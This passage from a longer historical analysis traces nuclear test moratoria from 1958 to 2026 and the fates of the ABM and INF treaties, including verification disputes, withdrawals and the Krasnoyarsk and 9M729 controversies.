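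Banning an activity early has advantages. Antarctica has no mining companies to lobby for repeal and no mine workers to compensate, and no government can complain, as Japan did over whaling, that others promised to let its industry return. By the time extraction could be profitable, governments and voters may have come to see an unmined Antarctica as normal. Having no industry to oppose it made the ban easy to negotiate, but also left it largely untested. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, took income from existing fleets and faced serious resistance from the start.

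## Nuclear test moratoria since 1958

Unlike Antarctic mining, nuclear testing was already routine when governments first suspended it, and it helped them develop new warheads. Nuclear-armed states have nevertheless stopped testing three times without a treaty requiring them to. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began the first halt in 1958, and it lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union began the second alone in 1985 and ended it after about eighteen months. The third began in stages between 1990 and 1996 and still holds, although the treaty meant to make it permanent has never entered into force.

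### The halt of 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Public alarm about radioactive fallout grew, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished an intensive series, announced that it would stop testing and called on the other two to follow. The timing angered President Eisenhower, whose next series was about to start. But his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned him that insisting on the freedom to test made the United States look militaristic.

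That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect secret tests. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the others did too, while the three governments negotiated a permanent ban. He secured Britain's participation by agreeing to share warhead design information with it.

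Each side tested as much as it could before the deadline. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) recounts that Eisenhower had the Atomic Energy Commission enlarge a Pacific test series because he expected to announce a pause afterwards. The Soviet Union held 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the halt should have begun. Eisenhower thought there had been "more testing than thinking" in the rush before the deadline, and he chose to overlook the two late tests in the hope that the Soviets would now stop.

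### Stalemate over inspection

The last American underground tests before the halt seemed to show that seismographs could reliably identify secret explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not above five. The United States therefore wanted many inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union at first demanded a veto over them and later offered a small fixed number each year. American officials usually had 20 a year in mind, and the Soviets three.

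The American figures were partly wrong. The Air Force office that analysed the tests had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and so how many suspicious tremors inspectors would have to investigate. Soviet negotiators challenged the numbers at the time, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. McDonnell treats the new data as perhaps the most important reason the halt failed, which would mean that the error contributed a good deal to the failure.

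In August 1959 the United States extended its pledge not to test through the end of the year, and the Soviet Union promised to refrain as long as the Americans and British did. When the American pledge expired, Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would continue to abstain. The halt lasted another twenty months without an American commitment.

Eisenhower had also approved a series of experiments with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT. Historians are unsure whether the experiments were meant to make weapons safer or to study how a state could hide a test. The experiments left open how small a nuclear explosion must be before it no longer counts as a test, and governments were still disputing this more than sixty years later.

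The two sides came closest to a treaty in the spring of 1960. They agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend without verification. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the suspension to last four or five years, while Eisenhower wanted two. A summit in Paris that May might have settled both points, but on 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory.

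France never joined the halt. It carried out its first test in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961, so Moscow could argue that a member of NATO was testing while the Soviet Union held back. The French tests probably mattered more as a Soviet argument than as a cause of the halt's end, since France was far behind both superpowers.

### The resumption of 1961

President Kennedy took office in January 1961 wanting a test ban, and inherited the same dispute. In April, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets were unlikely to have tested in secret, because being caught would have done them too much political damage. But in May Robert Komer, a member of Kennedy's staff, wrote that the main military argument for resuming tests was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests, more than what the United States would learn from its own.

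When Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna in June, he renewed his threats to cut off Western access to Berlin and insisted on no more than three inspections a year. Kennedy then told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible for ending them. In July his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended preparing to test.

The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. It announced its decision on 30 August 1961 and exploded a device on 1 September. No government could organise a series of tests in two days, so Soviet preparations must have started while the halt was still in force. The United States began underground tests on 15 September, but it had prepared them hastily, with poor instruments, and learned little. American atmospheric tests followed in the spring of 1962. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons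 in 1961 and 1962, or at least 12 a month from September 1961 on. In the six years before the halt, three countries together had averaged about three atmospheric tests a month.

Unless the one-pound experiments count as tests, the Soviet Union broke its 1959 promise not to resume testing first, as neither the United States nor Britain had tested in the meantime. The United States had made no such promise after 1959 and was itself looking for a way out of the moratorium.

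### The treaty that moved testing underground

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments keener on a test ban, but they still could not agree on inspections. The Kennedy administration had lowered its demand to eight or ten inspections a year, and the president was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided this dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other states could detect them without entering the country. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it the following month by 80 votes to 19. American military leaders accepted it on conditions that included continued underground testing.

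The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Burr and Montford conclude that it also helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. The United States had conducted 1,054 tests by 1992, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The three original parties have kept to the treaty, which restricted them relatively little because they could do most of the same work underground, though at greater expense.

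France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, and France conducted 50 in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Neither country's tests led the three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, to resume testing in the atmosphere.

### Gorbachev's unanswered halt

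The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. President Reagan declined. Gorbachev extended the halt through 1986, but the Soviet military then pressed him to resume testing, which he did in February 1987.

It is more surprising that this halt lasted so long than that it ended, since the United States kept testing. Gorbachev was using it to persuade Western voters and politicians, with some success. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, von Hippel (2019) writes that it had a substantial effect on Western public opinion. Democrats in Congress pressed Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, to end American testing if other countries did the same.

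### The halts of the early 1990s

Protests inside the Soviet Union contributed to the next halt. In February 1989 an underground explosion at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, leaked radioactive gas. Public anger there forced the site to close, and testing moved to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The Soviet Union held only one test there after the move, on 24 October 1990, and neither it nor Russia has announced another since. Gorbachev formally declared a one-year moratorium in October 1991, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin extended it. President Mitterrand of France also suspended testing in 1992, apparently to the surprise of his military.

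The US Congress responded that October with a law named after Senators Hatfield, Exon and Mitchell. The law stopped American testing for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 tests, at most five a year, only to add specific safety features to existing warheads or, in a few cases, to check reliability or help Britain, which used the American test site in Nevada. The United States was to stop testing altogether from 30 September 1996 unless another country tested.

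The exception in the last stage originally applied only to Russian tests. Thomas Graham, then a senior official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalls in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* that the sponsors widened it to tests by "another nation" to placate the White House. Bush's officials hoped a Chinese test would release the United States from the ban. Bush disliked the law but signed it because it was part of a spending bill that also funded a particle accelerator in Texas, a state that mattered in that year's election.

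### How the American halt survived 1993

The nine-month moratorium was due to end in mid-1993, soon after Bill Clinton became president. All the national security agencies at first favoured holding the 15 tests. Graham, by then the acting head of his agency, decided to argue for extending the moratorium.

His main arguments were that a new round of tests had little purpose and that it could ruin the chance of permanently extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the tests would try out new safety devices, which would have cost about $6 billion to install and which the military did not want to buy. The treaty's members would have to extend it or let it lapse in 1995, and many states without nuclear weapons regarded a test ban as their reward for joining.

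The new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, was responsible for the weapons laboratories. When her staff asked her to approve all 15 tests, she refused to sign until she understood the issue, and called in outside experts as well as the laboratory directors. Von Hippel, one of the outsiders, doubted the technical case for the tests, as did Ray Kidder, a retired weapons scientist. By von Hippel's recollection, one laboratory director then told O'Leary that the laboratories could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

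In late May, two laboratory experts told the cabinet-level meeting that the warheads would remain safe and reliable for at least ten years even if nobody did anything, and that they expected to solve later problems without tests. The secretaries of state and defense still wanted the 15 tests, which they regarded as part of a political bargain with Congress. Graham recalls that General Colin Powell, the top US military officer, deferred to O'Leary's technical judgement, but von Hippel heard that Powell opposed her. On 3 July Clinton extended the halt to September 1994, as long as no other country tested. He warned that he would prepare to test and ask Congress for approval if one did.

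After American intelligence saw China preparing a nuclear test, the cabinet officials met in September 1993 to decide how to respond. Under the policy they had just adopted, a Chinese test was a reason for the United States to resume testing. But the defense secretary, Les Aspin, who in May had wanted to test, now objected to letting China determine American policy, and everyone else agreed. China tested on 5 October, and Clinton renewed the American halt each year until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996.

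China conducted eight tests between October 1993 and July 1996. France resumed testing in 1995, carried out six tests and stopped for good in early 1996. Both governments knew that a ban was coming and wanted test data before it came, as the Americans and Soviets had in 1958. Russia, the United States and Britain did not respond with tests of their own.

### Why the 1996 treaty is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, including underground ones. Negotiators in Geneva needed consensus but had not reached it by August 1996, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). Clinton and 65 other leaders signed it on the first day it was open for signature.

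An annex to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 states that had nuclear weapons or might have been able to make them, and the treaty enters into force only when all 44 have ratified it. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* reports that by late 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44. Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

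The rule prevents the ban from binding some nuclear powers while leaving others free, but it also gives each of the 44 states a veto.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Approval required two-thirds of the votes, and the treaty did not get even a simple majority. Opponents doubted that the laboratories could maintain warheads without testing or that anyone could verify the ban, and some expected the United States to comply while other countries cheated. Von Hippel thinks the remaining states would probably ratify if the United States did. That is plausible for China, which has long seemed to be waiting for the United States, but less plausible for North Korea.

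The treaty's monitoring network works anyway, with more than 90% of its planned 337 stations and laboratories ready. It detects vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization, told Черненко in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview for Kommersant, that the network can detect an explosion of 500 tons of TNT or more anywhere in the world. That is half the yield its designers aimed for and about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. He said the network will never be able to detect explosions with yields close to zero.

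The treaty provides for inspections of suspected smaller explosions, but they cannot take place until it enters into force. In November 2026, about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia with about 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). It was the third such exercise in thirty years. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding difficulties threaten the monitoring work.

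Without the treaty in force, restraint depends on each government's own declaration and on the weaker duties that come with signing. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, so a lawyer could argue that the United States no longer has even this duty.

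In 2015 Graham and three colleagues sought a UN Security Council resolution to give the halt more legal force. It would have declared any nuclear test a threat to international peace and required all states to refrain from testing. Several Council members liked the idea, but none would propose it without approval from the United States, which did not give it.

### Tests since 1996

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature and fewer than twelve afterwards. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and both have observed a moratorium since. North Korea, which had already announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

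By Graham's account of the 1992 law, India's tests would have released the United States from its legal ban on testing, as Bush's officials had once hoped a Chinese test would. But the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China did not resume testing. Among the states that did test, only India was a main military rival of one of these five, China.

### Accusations and threats since 2019

In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the treaty's zero-yield standard, which allows no nuclear explosion of any size. Kimball (2019), in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*, reports that Russia denied the accusation and that its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called it a crude provocation. American officials have made similar charges against China, which denies them. The alleged explosions could fall far below the 500-ton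 threshold, so the monitoring network can neither confirm nor refute the charges.

Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States. This changed its legal position more than its behaviour. Russia remains a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. It also completed its 32 stations in the treaty's monitoring network that December and still transmits their data to Vienna.

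In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Observers disagreed about whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, and later statements by his vice president and defense secretary did not settle the question. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Moscow would resume testing only if Washington did so first, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

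American officials later made clear that they were considering nuclear explosions. *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said the United States would return to testing on an equal basis, though not with huge atmospheric blasts. He added that future talks might cover testing and how to verify it. The next month his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told a Senate committee that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) quotes him as saying that secret Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Some experts dispute that such tests took place.

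On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the blast imitated a "decoupled" nuclear explosion, which sends less shock into the surrounding rock. American officials accuse China of hiding tests of this kind. In 1958 Edward Teller, the physicist who then directed one of the American weapons laboratories, warned that decoupling could be used to hide tests.

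By mid-November 2026 no state had announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in 2017. Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, urged nuclear-armed states to observe their moratoria strictly, but thought it too optimistic to rule out a resumption of testing. He promised proportionate countermeasures if any country tested (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

### Did better monitoring make the difference?

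Monitoring improved greatly between the two main halts. In 1958 experts hoped to detect most underground explosions above five kilotons, but they soon feared that the true limit was 20. The threshold is now about 0.5 kilotons, so a state that tested full-sized warheads in secret would almost certainly be detected.

The Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests, so better detection would not have saved the first halt. Monitoring mattered in 1958 mainly because the dispute over inspections prevented a treaty, and because fear of secret Soviet tests weakened American support for the halt, even though intelligence agencies thought such tests unlikely.

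The test ban treaty's monitoring network cannot explain how the present halt began, because its construction started in 1997, after the five main nuclear powers had all stopped testing. But it has probably helped the halt last by limiting any cheating to very small explosions. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a test ban's limits on weapons development far outweighed anything a cheater could gain from such explosions. American governments seem to have taken much the same view, since they kept to the halt for years after accusing Russia of violating it.

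### Substitutes for testing

In 1958 weapons designers had no good substitute for tests. The technology was changing fast, and each side still expected to learn how to make warheads smaller and lighter. By 1993 the American laboratories had no specific doubts about the reliability of any warhead, and computers could do some of the work of testing.

The laboratories' bargain with O'Leary became the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains warheads without nuclear explosions. The White House guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year. The laboratories built powerful computers to simulate a warhead's implosion and checked the results against experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. One laboratory built a $3.5 billion facility whose 192 lasers compress tiny pellets of fusion fuel. Engineers made existing warheads more reliable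 by adding more of the gas that boosts the first stage of the explosion. Officials can therefore certify each year that the weapons work.

The substitutes for testing were expensive. By 2019 the United States was spending well above Cold War levels on its warhead programme, although it had about 80% fewer operational weapons than at the end of the Cold War. Von Hippel attributes only part of the increase to the substitutes. But the money gave the laboratories, which had fought test bans since the 1950s, a reason to accept one.

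Substitutes for testing help explain why the United States kept to the halt, but they explain less about why other countries did. India and Pakistan stopped after very few tests and had no programme comparable to the American one. The American decision to stop in 1993 also came before most of the substitutes existed, although the officials who made it expected them to work.

The order in which states stopped testing suggests a related explanation, that a state gives up testing once it has little left to learn. The United States and Russia, which had tested most, were the first to stop in the 1990s, while China and France ran further series of tests before stopping. In 1961 the Soviet Union, which was behind, resumed before the United States. The same reasoning suggests that the United States would lose if states generally resumed testing. The experts Losey consulted for *Experts* (2025) expected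 other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. India and Pakistan do not fit this pattern, and there are too few cases to put much weight on it.

### Readiness to resume

A state that can resume testing quickly has less to fear from a rival's surprise resumption, but it can also surprise its rivals. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice before it resumed testing in 1961. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but took more than six months to begin atmospheric tests, partly because Kennedy chose to wait. None of the moratorium declarations required longer notice. A treaty requiring six months' notice would have removed much of the Soviet head start, if the Soviet Union had complied.

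Governments were slower to resume testing in the later halts. Russia had lost its main test site in Kazakhstan, and Britain could not test without American permission. Five months after Trump's announcement, the United States was still working out what a testing programme would involve. This lack of readiness gives other governments time to respond and argue against a test. It may partly result from the halt's success, since a government that does not expect to test has little reason to keep crews and equipment ready. A determined government could still rebuild the capacity, so the lack of readiness is not a strong barrier.

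### Rivalry and who breaks the halt

Relations between the superpowers best match when the moratoria began and ended. The first ended during the Berlin crisis, and Gorbachev's failed while Reagan distrusted Soviet motives. The third began as the Cold War ended. McDonnell similarly argues that American leaders gave up on the first moratorium when they stopped expecting a long-term agreement and began trying to blame the Soviets for its failure.

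Yet hostility has not ended the present halt, which has survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the end of most other limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons. The superpowers' reconciliation in the 1990s probably allowed the halt to start, while the low value of further tests and the diplomatic damage from resuming them helped it survive later hostility. Because there have been so few halts, and relations, technology and monitoring all changed between them, it is impossible to separate these causes cleanly.

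Whether a halt survived a test also depended on which state tested. In 1961 the United States resumed testing within two weeks of the Soviet Union. After 1992 the American and Russian halt survived eight Chinese tests, six French ones, and the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests. Clinton's condition for the US moratorium, that no other country test, sounded automatic, but his government found reasons to ignore it when China tested.

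The current halt in testing has been unusually durable compared with other restrictions among great powers. At a 7% risk of ending each year, about the rate for the arms limits considered earlier, it would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting the 34 years since the last American test. But Russia has said it will resume testing if the United States does, and American officials justify a return to testing by accusing Russia and China of testing already. The monitoring network cannot confirm or rule out that accusation. An American test based on it would meet Russia's condition for resuming, even if the accusation were false.

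## The ABM, INF and New START treaties

For more than fifty years, at least one treaty limited the nuclear forces of the United States and its main rival, first the Soviet Union and then Russia. The last, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had withdrawn from two earlier ones, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. All three treaties had a supreme-interests withdrawal clause, but neither side used it to leave New START.

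### Why the superpowers limited missile defence

The ABM Treaty (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972) let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two areas against long-range missiles: its capital and one field of missile silos. Each area could have at most 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow, which Russia still operates. The United States chose a silo field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but soon closed the site because it was not worth the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's treaty catalogue, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

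The ABM Treaty banned any missile defence of a whole country. It also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and it required new early-warning radars to be on the country's edge and face outward. Large radars take years to build, so one in the wrong place would have been an early sign that a country was preparing a national defence.

The two governments agreed to stay largely undefended because each relied on its ability to retaliate. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one of them also has 100 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. The interceptors would stop only a tenth of a full attack. But if their owner struck first and destroyed 90% of the other side's warheads, only 100 would remain to retaliate, and the interceptors could stop them all. Even a modest defence could therefore make a first strike more tempting in a crisis, and the other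 side would probably respond by building more missiles. The treaty's preamble likewise links limits on defence to a slower race in offensive weapons and a lower risk of nuclear war.

The ABM Treaty had unlimited duration, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites. A joint commission handled complaints and reviewed the treaty every five years.

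### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' edition of the treaty reports that whenever the United States raised a question in the commission, the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the matter. A dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was harder to settle. American satellites found the radar under construction in 1983, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration called it a violation, while Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking satellites. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to demolish it, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar had violated the treaty.

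The dispute lasted six years, and the United States could have tried to end the treaty over it. It was easier to resolve because the radar was huge, impossible to hide and unfinished, so the Soviet Union could give it up without losing a working weapon. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted further agreements with the West.

The United States was straining the treaty too. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield based partly in space. *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, a Council on Foreign Relations timeline by Masters and Baumgartner, recounts that American officials interpreted the treaty broadly to allow the development and testing of such systems. The Soviets insisted that research stay in the laboratory. At Reykjavik in 1986, this disagreement prevented Reagan and Gorbachev from agreeing to abolish their offensive nuclear weapons within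 ten years.

### How the ABM Treaty ended

After the Cold War, American governments cared more about stopping a few missiles from a smaller state than about stopping a massive Soviet attack. In July 1998 a commission set up by Congress warned that long-range missiles were spreading, and the next month North Korea tested a three-stage missile. In February 1999 the Clinton administration began asking Russia to amend the ABM treaty to permit a limited national missile defence.

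Russia refused to amend the ABM Treaty. It doubted that a small American missile defence system would stay small, and thought Washington was exaggerating the threat from other countries. Some observers believed Russia also expected the United States to keep to the treaty, in which case refusing an amendment would prevent the system from being built.

Clinton could not easily have relaxed the ABM treaty even with Russia's consent. In 1997 the two countries agreed on how to distinguish permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from restricted ones. Clinton never sent these agreements to the Senate because he did not expect to win the necessary 67 votes. Many Republican senators thought that even a modified treaty would obstruct strong defences. Relaxing the treaty was therefore difficult because both Russia, which wanted to keep the limits, and Americans who wanted to end them opposed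 it.

In 2001 President George W. Bush proposed that the United States and Russia set the ABM Treaty aside together. Russia asked him to name the treaty changes he needed for his testing programme. According to some reports, it also wanted the right to judge whether each test was allowed, which Bush would not accept. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal* reports that Putin said he had been ready to be flexible, but complained that "nothing specific was given to us".

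On 13 December 2001 the United States notified Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, said the treaty kept the government from developing protection against future missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. The exit clause allowed withdrawal over events that "have jeopardized" a party's supreme interests, so a strict reader might have objected that Bush was describing a future danger. But the clause let the departing state decide whether that condition was met. In a statement the same day, Putin (2001) acknowledged the right to leave and called the decision a mistake, but said it did not threaten Russia, which could penetrate missile defences.

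American critics were less restrained. The Arms Control Association (2001) called withdrawal neither necessary nor prudent. It feared that leaving the treaty would hurt relations with Russia, China and American allies and weaken efforts against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. Within days, builders broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty had banned, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a history on the website Atomic Archive. The United States declared its interceptors there operational in late 2004. Russia thus had about three years from the notice of withdrawal to prepare, mostly because the system took so long to build.

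### Russia's response

Russia responded by renouncing START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Russia's parliament had approved START II in 2000 on the understanding that the ABM Treaty would survive. Russia also had a military reason to keep missiles with several warheads, because they are a fairly cheap way to overwhelm a defence. In December 2001, Mikhail Margelov, who chaired the foreign affairs committee of the parliament's upper house, suggested that leaving START II could be the "most effective and pragmatic option", according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. But the Congressional Research Service regards the response as largely symbolic, because START II had never entered into force and seemed unlikely to.

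The two countries continued to reduce their offensive forces. In May 2002, during the notice period, Bush and Putin signed a short treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty had no inspections of its own.

Russia's more serious response came in March 2018, when Putin presented several new weapons, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. It is hard to know how many of them Russia would have built anyway. The Soviet Union had already begun work on gliding warheads, and blaming Washington for an arms programme was politically useful. But all these weapons can avoid or exhaust missile defences, and the treaty's supporters had long warned that more defence would lead to new offensive weapons.

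### The president's power to leave

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify who may end one. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress, and 32 members of the House of Representatives, led by Dennis Kucinich, sued him. In December 2002 a federal judge dismissed the case. He held that the members had not suffered the kind of personal injury needed to sue, and that the dispute was a political question for Congress and the president to settle.

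In a similar case in 1979, the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss a challenge by Senator Barry Goldwater and others to President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The justices disagreed on the reason. Four considered the dispute a political question, while a fifth thought the case premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president. Neither case established that the president has the power to withdraw from treaties, but presidents have done so and no court has stopped them.

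Congress has tried to make it harder for presidents to leave treaties. It passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the president gave notice of withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, a 1992 agreement on reconnaissance flights over members' territory. President Trump's administration disregarded the law as unconstitutional, and the United States left the treaty in November 2020. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Courts have not tested that law.

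Russian law gives parliament a vote on leaving a ratified treaty, but this has not been much of an obstacle for Putin. Both houses approved his suspension of New START the day after he announced it.

An American president acting alone can therefore withdraw from a treaty, but replacing it requires the votes of 67 senators. This makes any withdrawal hard to reverse, even if the next president wants to.

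### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. It did not cover missiles based on ships or aircraft.

In 1979 NATO decided to offer talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles while preparing to deploy its own in Europe. Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles, and many observers thought the Soviets would never agree. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive. The talks resumed in January 1985, and the Soviet Union under Gorbachev later accepted a worldwide ban and intrusive inspections.

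By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Of these, 846 were American, which leaves 1,846 Soviet missiles, more than twice as many, though the Congressional Research Service gives a Soviet figure of about 1,750. Both sides could keep the warheads and guidance systems for other uses. Inspectors visited bases and storage sites, some at short notice, and watched the gates of one missile plant in each country around the clock.

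The INF Treaty's ban had unlimited duration and the same six-month exit clause as the ABM Treaty, but inspections ended, as planned, in May 2001. The parties then had to rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence to detect a new missile. This was suitable while neither side wanted such missiles, but it left the treaty less prepared for a time when one side did.

### The dispute over the 9M729

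Russia was losing interest in the INF treaty by 2007, when it said it might leave, partly in response to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. Some analysts thought Russia was also worried about missiles in China and other nearby countries, which the treaty did not bind.

In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia first denied that the missile existed. After the United States named it, Russia admitted that it existed but denied testing it to a forbidden range. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said he believed Russia had disguised the tests. The INF treaty allowed a country to test sea-based and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. He said Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then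 less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, so that each test looked legal by itself.

According to American officials, Russia began deploying the missile in late 2016. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister in Moscow and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, since nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its canister. Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty too, saying that launchers at a missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Arms control experts suggested that each side let the other inspect the disputed equipment, but the governments never arranged the inspections.

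The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar had been easier to resolve because both sides could see the radar. The evidence on the 9M729 came from secret intelligence, and Russia already had the missile in service. By American accounts, Russia had begun flight tests in the late 2000s, about a decade before the United States left the treaty. That is longer than the six or seven years after which cheating became worthwhile in the earlier worked example, although Russia had the missile in service for less than three years of that time.

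On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. It gave notice in early February 2019, citing Russia's violation, and suspended its own obligations. Russia also suspended the treaty, which ended on 2 August. NATO members supported the American decision.

China's role in the US decision to leave the INF Treaty is disputed. China had never been a party and had built a large force of missiles that the treaty would have banned. Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that such missiles made up about 95% of China's land-based missile force. Trump also mentioned China when he announced the withdrawal. Joining would have required China to give up most of its missile force, and it refused.

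### Missiles after the treaty

The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended. The Pentagon had been funding research on such a missile since late 2017, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody built or flew one. This legal preparation removed much of the protection that a notice period is meant to give. The test used the same type of launcher as the one in Romania, which Russia took as proof of its earlier accusation.

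Putin promised in 2019 that Russia would not deploy missiles of this class in any region unless the United States did so first. In 2020 he offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia and to discuss mutual checks. NATO dismissed the moratorium as not credible because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

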